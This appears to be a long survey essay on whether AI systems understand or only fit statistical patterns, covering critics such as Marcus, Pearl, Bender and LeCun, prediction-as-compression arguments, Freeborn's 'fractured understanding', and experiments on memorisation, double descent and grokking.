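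Handling a wide range of inputs doesn't imply any grasp of what they represent. A pocket calculator correctly adds numbers that nobody has entered before, but it has no model of the money or apples the user is counting. Conversely, a program for one toy railway might contain an accurate map of the track but be useless on any other layout.

The distance claim can also be true or false independently of the others. A system could have a wide range and a good model of the world and still lack something people have, such as the ability to keep learning after its release. And even if the range claim is true and a system can handle only cases similar to its training data, those data keep growing. If they came to cover nearly all the mental work that people do, the system could still do most of that work.

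### Near and far from the training data

The claim that neural networks work only within the range of their training examples owes most to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on even numbers and found that it failed on odd ones. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the method and attributed many of them to neural networks' reliance on interpolation, or filling in answers between known examples. He argued that they cannot extrapolate, or go beyond the region those examples cover, so they "start to break down on cases further out in the periphery".

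The even-number experiment shows how this can happen. Marcus wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit was 0 in every training example. A weight's gradient is 0 when its input is 0, so gradient descent never changed the weights leading out of that unit. The output unit for the last digit learned to always give 0. When Marcus entered 15 (1111 in binary), the network returned 14 (1110). Adding hidden units or layers didn't help.

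Marcus found similar failures in much larger systems. One network had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such networks had never learned the concepts of a wall or a paddle. With this conclusion, he moved from the range claim to the content claim.

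Some of the ten problems look dated. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that of a "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. Language models now do this routinely, since attention lets them use a definition given in the prompt. Marcus also thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Marcus did, however, qualify nearly all the headings in the list with the words "thus far".

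These changes have weakened the examples more than the underlying argument. A modern model was trained on many definitions and many accounts of sharp objects going into soft ones, so a defender can say that engineers moved the training data closer to the questions and that the networks generalize no further beyond it than before. Test scores can refute this only if the problems are known to be unlike anything in the training data. Such problems also interest François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

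### The proposal to add symbols

Marcus's remedy is symbol manipulation, which he explained in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). Symbols stand for things, and a rule can operate on them whatever they stand for. Anyone who hears that plonk implies queegle, and that queegle is not true, can infer that plonk is not true either, without knowing what the words mean. In the same way, x = y + 2 holds for every value of y. Giving y a particular value, such as 5, is called binding. A one-line program that binds x to its input and returns x would have handled the odd numbers perfectly.

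Marcus proposes hybrid systems that keep neural networks for perception and use symbolic programs for abstract reasoning, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes several ways to build them. Engineers can add logical rules to the loss, so that training penalises outputs that break them. A language model can translate a question into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. It can also guide a search for a proof while a separate program checks each step, as in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics. Belle and Marcus consider neurosymbolic AI probably necessary for further progress but not sufficient.

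Hybrid systems can learn from much less data than purely neural ones. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao describes a hybrid in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

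Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods can also generalise better than purely neural systems. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural robot controller 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not encountered before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural controllers never finished. But the hybrid was built for this kind of task, as Marcus points out, and much of the appeal of language models is that one system can handle thousands of tasks.

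A weakness of the neurosymbolic argument is its definition of a hybrid. Belle and Marcus include language models that use code interpreters, though they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. By that standard, the leading products are already hybrids because the software around their models runs code, so an argument about the limits of purely neural systems doesn't directly apply to them.

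Purely neural systems have also done better than the argument suggests. DeepSeek's R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition without a calculator or code interpreter. A conventional program checked R1's answers during training, which defenders of symbolic AI can cite in reply, but the finished network solved the competition problems without that program.

### Seeing and doing

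Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped create the modern mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone acted, such as whether a headache would go away if I took an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Information from one level alone cannot answer questions at a higher level.

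A barometer, which Pearl used as an example in an interview with The Peterman Post, shows the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose the needle points to "low" on half of all days. It rains on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should expect rain with a probability of 0.8:

P(rain | low) = 0.8

Now suppose someone pushes the needle to "low" every morning. The needle no longer depends on the air pressure, so it carries no information about the weather, and it rains as often as it always did. Pearl writes "do" for an action of this kind:

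P(rain | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

You can't tell from the records of needle positions and rain that 0.45 is the right answer. If low readings caused rain, the records would look the same, but pushing the needle would raise the probability of rain to 0.8. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and a million more days of records wouldn't change that. To choose between them, you need an experiment or prior knowledge of how barometers work.

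Pearl argued that a deep learning network that fits observed data stays at the level of association, however large the data set or well designed the loss function, and so cannot be the basis for human-level AI.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies only if the data are passive observations. Text is different because people write down what they did and what happened next. Drug trials, repair manuals and recipes report interventions, and a textbook may state that moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. Pearl accepted this in an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, saying that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

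Pearl tested ChatGPT with a story in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had held back. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the other soldier would have fired. Pearl gave this an A+ but denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, since he expected to have to prompt it from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. On Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, another causality researcher recalled expecting language models to fail, then seeing one answer that smoking causes lung cancer but lung cancer does not cause smoking. Correct answers to such familiar questions are weak evidence of causal reasoning, because so many texts contain them.

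Models now also learn by doing, through reinforcement learning. An agent can run a small experiment by changing one line of a program and seeing what difference it makes. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn which of the moves it has tried work best, but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried or about the combined effect of two actions. This is too strong as a general statement, since chess networks choose good moves in positions that never came up in training. Experiments are needed to find out how far such learning carries over to new actions, because Pearl's three levels do not determine this.

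In the interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl says language models summarise world models that people have already written down. He proposes testing whether a model can work as a scientist when given raw data and some experiments to run, but no access to articles from the internet. This is a demanding standard, because human scientists also start from what others have written. But Pearl makes a fair comparison with a baby, who works out which toys make a noise without reading anything.

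### Form without meaning

The best-known argument for the content claim comes from linguistics. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the link between form and what the speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

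"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out useful advice.

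The story combines a prediction with a point about definitions. The prediction is that a system trained on form will fail when it has to reason about a new situation. This holds for an octopus that has overheard two people, but a language model has read a vast number of texts about bears, sticks and weapons and can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller can answer that the advice is still only recombined form, because nothing has connected the words to actual bears. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument about what "meaning" is, and we can then no longer use the argument to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

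Another reply accepts the argument but denies that it applies to present models. The argument covers systems trained only on form, and many models now also train on images, the results of running code and the outcomes of their own actions. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the text of Java programs, and never on what they do, could not learn to run one. Today's coding models are also trained on what programs do, so for code the link between form and meaning is no longer missing. For coconuts the link is only partial, since a photograph shows what a coconut looks like but not how heavy it is.

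*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". The paper is largely about the risks of ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and financial cost. In lecture slides, Bender defines a stochastic parrot as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, as they do with any fluent English. This warning is sound, because fluency is poor evidence of understanding. "Haphazardly" fits less well now that developers train models on whether the programs they write pass tests, since one misplaced symbol can make a program fail.

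### Language models as Markov chains

Højer (2025) states this view mathematically in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. A Markov chain is a process that moves randomly from state to state, with the probabilities for the next state depending only on the present one. A language model fits this description because its state is the text in its input, which has a maximum length, and the network uses that text to assign a probability to each possible next token. The rule that turns states into probabilities is called a Markov kernel.

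Højer proposes to describe reasoning in terms of invariance, meaning how little a model's probabilities change when a problem's wording changes but its logic does not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no puzzle, but only 0.7 when the name Anna is changed to Maria throughout. The two probabilities differ by 0.2, whereas a perfect reasoner's would differ by 0. Pretraining does not require a difference of 0, so Højer concludes that apparent logic in a model's output reflects regularities in its data, and that researchers should speak of statistical inference rather than reasoning.

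The measure is useful, but the Markov description puts almost no limit on what a model can compute. Any computer with a finite memory also fits it. A laptop's state is everything in its memory, and its next state depends only on the present one and on what the user types. A program that applies the rules of logic without error is a Markov chain whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the symbolic reasoners that Marcus wants to add would be Markov chains too.

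Calling a language model a Markov kernel doesn't specify how it calculates its probabilities. The model can't be a table of which words tend to follow which, as in the simple text generators also called Markov chains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible inputs, while a large model has around a trillion weights, so the network has to calculate its probabilities by some procedure.

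The real limit is memory. A million tokens from that vocabulary hold about 2 megabytes of information, far less than a laptop's memory, though a harness that saves notes in files raises this limit. Højer grants that written-out reasoning lets a model compute strictly more, but replies that the model is still optimising for the most likely next token given a body of text. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. Højer's better point is that nothing guarantees logical consistency. A model may still be consistent without a guarantee, so researchers have to measure it.

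### Explanations that nobody has tested

The Yale philosopher Floridi, with Morley and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about abduction in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. Language models often produce explanations like this. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then pick the battery as more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model is reproducing the way mechanics write about cars. In their view, its core is random sampling from learned probabilities, and only its output looks like abduction.

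They also argue that language models can propose hypotheses but have no way to test them against the world, which helps explain why the models sometimes invent sources or medical conditions.

Floridi and colleagues answer several objections, including that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that the training data may have included many similar problems, and that a small change in format can make the models fail. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that such changes cause failures. If every success is put down to familiar patterns and every failure to a lack of reasoning, no result could count against the pattern-recognition view. Altered problems offer a fair test because, if the view is right, models should fail on them where people adapt.

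The account covers text-only models that complete text. Floridi and colleagues accept that other systems can supply the missing checks, but say this proves their point because the model needed help. But a doctor also needs help, such as a blood test, to confirm a diagnosis. When a coding agent suggests the cause of a bug, changes the program and runs it again, the model and its tools together have proposed an explanation and tested it.

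### What the critics think is missing

LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, criticizes the reliance on text. According to NYU (2026), where he is a professor, he told The New York Times in January 2026 that the industry's focus on large language models was leading to a "dead end", and called for systems that better understand the physical world. In talks and interviews he has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model has read. He wants networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next and what an action would change, and that use these predictions to plan.

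LeCun has also argued that producing text one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. But reasoning models can recover from errors by checking their work and starting again, and R1-Zero became more accurate as its solutions grew longer. The argument that AI needs to learn from the physical world is stronger, at least for robots. It is less clear why a system would need to understand falling objects to write software or do algebra.

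LeCun's alternative would still consist of neural networks that fit patterns in data, so his criticism concerns which patterns the networks learn and from what data, rather than pattern fitting itself.

LeCun and Marcus both expect language models to fall short, but they disagree about neurosymbolic approaches. LeCun has called these "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to *Scientific American*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". He had argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods using more computing power to learn and search repeatedly outperform methods built on human knowledge. In a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, however, the vast majority said neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level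 AI, and most thought symbolic AI would have to play a large part.

The critics' positions have diverged as the systems have improved. In early 2026, Marcus called the programming agent Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but "obviously not AGI", and he sees the spread of code interpreters and other symbolic tools as support for his proposal. LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company that works on models of the physical world. Pearl has come closest to accepting language models as part of a route to human-level AI. He told The Peterman Post that he sees no impediment to getting there by combining their abilities with a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals. That route would be much shorter than LeCun's, which starts again with different data and a different kind of network.

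## The case that learning to predict produces understanding

Several of the researchers who built language models argue that anything that predicts a large and varied body of text well enough has to represent the things the text describes, because those things affect which words come next. People who dismiss the models because they "only predict the next word" assume that a system can predict words well without much grasp of what the words are about. If the researchers are right, the content claim (that models hold only surface associations) is false.

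### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. The transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) records his conversation with Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA. Sutskever imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a system predicts that word better the more it understands of the story.

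The general argument is about compression, which is mathematically the same task as prediction. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, standard methods can store that word in about −log₂(p) bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10, so better predictions make a shorter file. The same model is then used to recover the text from the file.

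The way to make a file very short is to find the rule behind the data. For example, on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 110 + 5 = 2. Storing all 12,769 answers in the clock's addition table one by one takes about 87,000 bits, while storing the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" takes a few hundred. Sutskever argued that a network that compresses text very well must likewise extract the "hidden secrets" in it. He called text "a projection of the world" because people write about the world.

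His early evidence was a small recurrent network that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable. Happy and angry customers write different words, so tracking their mood improves the predictions. The example is modest, because a critic can call a review's tone a surface feature of the text.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, makes the same argument about the phrase "glorified autocomplete". He says the "only way" for a system to be really good at predicting the next word is to understand what people are saying. According to R&D World, he has told a conference audience that people understand language much as these models do, by using features of the words in context rather than symbolic rules. When critics point out that models make up false statements, Hinton replies that people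 do this all the time, as Marcus reports in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. That reply removes one argument against the view that models understand, without giving evidence that they do.

Learning to predict human writing doesn't limit a system to the writers' level, either. A chemist only has to read an instrument to report the melting point of a new alloy, but a model needs some knowledge of alloys to predict it. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever went further and suggested that a good enough predictor could work out from data on ordinary people what someone far more intelligent would do. This is more speculative, since it relies on the kind of extrapolation that would contradict the range claim.

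### The gap between an incentive and a result

One part of the compression argument is a theorem. Suppose a random process produces the data with probabilities p, and a model predicts them with probabilities q. Then

average loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

H is the uncertainty no model can remove, and D is a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the process. Training therefore always rewards a model for getting closer to the true probabilities. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

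The best possible predictor of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time needs to contain only the number 0.8, and nothing about the coin's shape or how it spins. So a system can match the probabilities of a process without representing the process itself. The argument that prediction produces understanding is stronger for richer data, because it is hard to see how a system could give the right probabilities for millions of different stories without keeping track of characters and motives.

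Real models also never reach the minimum loss, and a model can get much of the possible reduction in loss from simple regularities. Suppose the detective novel has five suspects. A blind guess gives the culprit a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61, and a model that has solved the mystery might give 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. But a model could also learn that the culprit in such books is rarely the person the police arrest first, and is often someone helpful with a perfect alibi. If this rule of thumb raises the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.69. A model that follows none of the clues can therefore get about three fifths of the improvement that comes from solving the mystery.

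Solving the mystery also brings little reward, since in a novel of 100,000 tokens the right answer lowers the average loss by only 0.000015 compared with a blind guess. But other words depend on the plot too, including the culprit's lies and the detective's questions, which supports Sutskever's argument. A model that tracks who knows what can predict thousands of words slightly better, both in this novel and in other stories.

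Hinton's "only way" is the weakest step in the argument. Andrew Gelman disputes it in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), drawing on his own experience as a statistician. In research meetings, Gelman often answers by association, because one problem reminds him of another. These answers are useful but shallow, and now and then he has to stop and reason. He compares the difference to that between jogging and running. His colleague Bob Carpenter replied that a system needs to know who did what to whom to hold a conversation at all. Carpenter also passed on an idea from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that learning turns chains of reasoning into quick associations. If so, Gelman's effortless answers may draw on years of earlier reasoning, and introspection is a poor guide to how much understanding they need.

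An incentive to learn something is also useless if the training method can't learn it. Gradient descent fails to learn parity on long strings, even though doing so would lower the loss. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild notes in *The New Associationism* (2026) that general-purpose networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of moving objects unless researchers build in special support. The compression argument gives a good reason to look for world models inside networks, but only experiments can show whether training has produced them.

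### What a simple objective can produce

Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict words cannot be doing anything as complex as thinking. Keller and Eisenmann call this a misconception about optimisation. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Humans went on to do mathematics, which natural selection can hardly have favoured directly. Complicated abilities can develop because they help with a simple goal, and people can then use them for something else.

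The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing. It doesn't show that a simple objective is enough to produce sophisticated processing, because bacteria evolved under the same objective for billions of years and do no mathematics. The result also depends on other factors, which for a network include the variety of the data, the architecture and the abilities that gradient descent can reach by small steps.

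Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) adds a second comparison. Evolution couldn't write everything a person needs to know into the genome, so it produced brains that learn, and Alexander says they do this by constantly predicting their next sensory input. If so, people are also "just" predictors at the level where language models are. This comparison depends on a disputed theory of the brain, so it is weaker support than the comparison with evolution, which does not.

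Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating cognition as all or nothing. Abilities come in degrees, among people as well. A child who can add two-digit numbers but gets lost with longer ones understands some arithmetic. Similarly, a model that fails a task on which people succeed may still have the ability to some degree.

This is right, but it shouldn't excuse every failure. A model that fails on a much harder version of a puzzle may have a real but limited ability. But if a model fails because someone changed a character's name, it probably didn't solve the original puzzle using the ability the puzzle was meant to test.

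### Learning by association

Psychologists had a similar argument about people long before language models. Associationists held that animals and humans learn by gradually adjusting associations through experience, as when Pavlov's dog learned to expect food after a bell. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks, which learn in a related way, do only "a sort of statistical modeling" and could not acquire the systematic rules of human thought. Rothschild argues that deep learning's success has nearly destroyed the objection that such learning is too weak.

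The connection with neural networks is close. An influential theory of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, uses this rule:

change in association = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected)

If food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the dog's expectation of food rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49 over three pairings of the bell with food. Gradient descent gives the same formula for a one-layer network that adds up its weighted inputs, if the loss is half the squared error and each input is 1 when a signal is present and 0 when it is not.

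Rothschild's main evidence is that researchers have turned so many problems into this kind of error correction. A language model corrects its predictions of the next token. An image generator learns to predict the random noise that engineers have added to a picture, and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A chess program learns to predict how promising a position will turn out to be.

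Rothschild defends a modest form of associationism. He argues only that if these systems are useful models of human learning, they support the idea that human learning has one gradual, error-driven mechanism at its core. The systems also depend on structures such as attention, which the associationists never imagined. And the systems' success doesn't show that people start as blank slates, since infants may be born with expectations about numbers, space and other people.

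He also distinguishes how a system learns from how it works after training. He writes that the product of associationist training is "not itself associationist". A model that solves a problem step by step is running a procedure it learned in training, and this can look much more like reasoning than like conditioning. The mechanism claim, that these systems fit statistical patterns, therefore doesn't establish the content claim.

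Whether the analogy with people holds is an open question. In its favour, dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But language models train on far more text than anyone could read, and Sutskever himself told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called a very fundamental problem. Even if people and networks share a mechanism for correcting errors, people seem to learn much more from each example.

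### Real but fractured understanding

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". On some accounts a system understands a subject if it performs well enough, while others also require suitable representations inside it. Freeborn proposes a definition of the latter kind. A system understands a property of some target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, if it meets four conditions:

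- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property through real regularities, rather than by memorising cases.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. For a network, these include the fixed steps that turn the target's state into input numbers and the output numbers into an answer.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

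The second condition can be tested by changing a situation in ways that should make no difference and checking that the system's answer stays about the same. For example, a program that recognises cows should still recognise them on a beach. Compression alone isn't enough, because a program that relies on grass in the background has also found a regularity in its training photographs, but one that has little to do with cows.

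Freeborn applies the definition to four small cases. In the first, a network with 4,481 parameters learned a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. It was trained on the values of a formula at 262,144 points in space. The formula is zero on the torus, negative inside it and positive outside, and the data contained nothing about holes. The surface where the network's output is zero is made of flat facets, but it has exactly one hole, like the torus, so the network got a global property right from local data.

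It is less clear that the network meets the fourth condition, because separate software extracts the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn counts that software as part of the system, but in a footnote he calls the extraction step a tool of the human investigator.

The second case uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of the system learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations and captured some real regularities, such as the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponded to the shape of the orbit. Freeborn built Kepler's ellipses into the other version, so training only had to set the numbers. This version found an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096, close to the modern value of about 0.093. Its estimate of the Martian year, 687.05 days, was almost exact.

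This shows how much the choice of variables matters, but it isn't evidence that networks discover such variables themselves, since Freeborn supplied the ellipse.

The other two cases are stronger, and both involve transformers. One transformer learned addition on the 113-hour clock from 60% of the possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right. The other was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity.

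Freeborn concludes that deep networks often understand properties of their targets, but that this understanding is usually fractured. A fractured system relies on many separate regularities, each of which works only in its own region, so it can fail suddenly when a small change moves an input from one region to another. Its internal variables also tend to differ from the natural ones for the subject. The first Mars system, for example, had curves of sky position but no orbit.

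Success in one part of such a patchwork is poor evidence of success in another. In Newton's physics, by contrast, the flight of a cannonball is evidence about the Moon, because the same laws cover both.

Training tends to produce patchworks because a large network can fit the same data in many ways, and gradient descent often reaches a collection of partial solutions before a single general one. Once the loss is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise. The network usually finds a unified solution only if the subject has a simple rule and training adds pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights.

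Much human understanding is fractured too. A physicist doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and Freeborn thinks the same skill would probably fail on the Moon. He leaves open the case of large language models, where he separates whether a model understands the structure of language from whether this gives it any understanding of the world.

### Whether the definition asks too little

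One objection is that Freeborn's conditions for understanding are too easy to meet. A pocket calculator seems to meet all four for addition, yet most people would deny that it understands anything. The calculator contains a circuit with the same structure as addition, its keys and display connect the circuit to numbers, and it works out each sum instead of looking it up.

Freeborn calls the definition deliberately thin and doesn't offer it as an account of the everyday word. He holds that understanding concerns a particular property and comes in degrees, so a calculator can count as a very narrow case. Critics who find this absurd can use another word, such as "competence", without changing any testable claim. The definition still separates a system that has stored answers from one that tracks a regularity, which affects how each handles new cases. Meeting it doesn't show that a system understands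 in every sense people care about. Freeborn sets aside causal understanding, which Pearl considers essential.

None of these conditions requires conscious experience. Sutskever points out that models trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, though they have never seen a colour. Such a model understands something about colour in a functional sense, because it can use the relations between colours to answer questions. The evidence in this debate consists of correct answers, errors and the structure of networks, and none of it is evidence for or against the model having conscious experience.

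### Where the predictions differ

In functional terms, the three positions lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Test | Surface patterns only | Prediction produces understanding | Fractured understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases of a known rule | Accuracy falls as cases get less like the training data | Accuracy stays high wherever the rule applies | Accuracy is high in some regions and drops suddenly in others |
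| Activity inside the network | No internal variables track the subject and affect the answers | Such variables exist, and get more accurate as prediction improves | Such variables exist for some properties, often in an unexpected form |
| Irrelevant changes to a familiar problem | Failures are common | Failures are rare, and rarer in better predictors | Some kinds of change cause failures and others don't |

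The first and third tests depend on knowing what the training data contained. Freeborn's position is also the hardest to test, because it implies a mixture of success and failure, and almost any set of results is a mixture. To test it properly, researchers would have to examine a network's internal patchwork, predict which inputs it will get wrong, and then try those inputs.

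## Whether networks memorise examples or find the underlying rule

The claim that present AI works only on cases close to its training data is hard to test on a large language model, because nobody can list everything in that data. In experiments with small networks, researchers choose every training example and can check every possible new case. Some of these networks found an exact rule even though they had ample room to memorise their examples.

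### Random labels

A network can get a perfect training score by storing each example or by finding what the examples have in common. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether a network's capacity determines which it does in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. One ship might now be labelled a cat and another a frog, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

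A network with 1.65 million parameters learned every one of the randomly assigned labels for 50,000 training photographs, but scored 9.8% on the test photographs, about the same as guessing. When the same network was trained on the correct labels with the same settings, it also learned every training label, and it got 85.8% of the test photographs right.

The network had far more capacity than it needed to memorise the list. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any n answers to n inputs of d numbers each, using 2n + d parameters. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters.

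Networks are large enough to memorise their training data, so limited capacity can't explain why they generalise. Nor does having that capacity show that a network memorised its data, because the networks compared here had the same capacity and differed only in their training labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. These networks learned the general pattern and also memorised the exceptions.

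### Double descent

According to the textbook account of overfitting, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more parameters. It first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model also fits accidents of the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept adding parameters and found that the error then falls a second time, often below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

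Error on new data peaks when the model can only just fit all its training data. In one experiment, networks with a single hidden layer learned to recognise handwritten digits from 4,000 images. Each network produced ten outputs per image, so it had 40,000 numbers to fit, and the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

At that point there is usually only one way to fit the data exactly, and the curve has to twist to match every random error in the data. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and the training method in effect determines which one is found. For example, if two weights only need to add up to 2, the pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Smaller weights tend to give smoother curves. When Belkin and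 colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random ReLU units, their measure of the weights' overall size was about 695. With 4,000 units it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave in the same way, and that older theory covers them. One such result limits the error by how far a model can be compressed. With probability 1 − δ,

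error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where "bits" is the model's compressed length and n is the number of examples. Take n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If a model fits all its examples and compresses to 8,000 bits, its error on new cases is at most 24%. A model that has stored 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which puts the limit above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing.

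This still doesn't explain why training finds models that compress well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that a single model's simplicity depends on the chosen encoding, and that calling the preferred models "simple" hides a substantive assumption. The objection is right at least about smoothness, since a preference for smooth functions suits photographs but not parity, which changes whenever a single bit flips.

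Double descent probably matters less for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how these models improve with size. DeepSeek-V3-Base had about 22 training tokens for every parameter, so it couldn't have stored all its training text word for word.

### Sums on a clock

Researchers found the clearest case of a network moving from memorising examples to learning a rule by accident. According to MIT Technology Review, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI were teaching small models arithmetic and left some runs going for days instead of hours. The models had long since memorised their examples but could not solve new ones. When the researchers came back, the models had learned to solve new examples too.

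*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named the effect and studied it on tables of operations modulo 97, or arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits. In the most extreme run, a transformer trained on half of the division table was almost perfect on those examples within 1,000 steps. It got almost none of the other half right until step 100,000, and was close to perfect on it only near step 1,000,000.

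In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the possible sums, about 3,830. The model soon got all of these right, and after around 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all of the other 8,900 right.

A network can't get this result by copying the answer from a similar example. On a clock, changing one of the two numbers always changes the sum, so the stored answer to 9 + 6 is wrong for 9 + 5.

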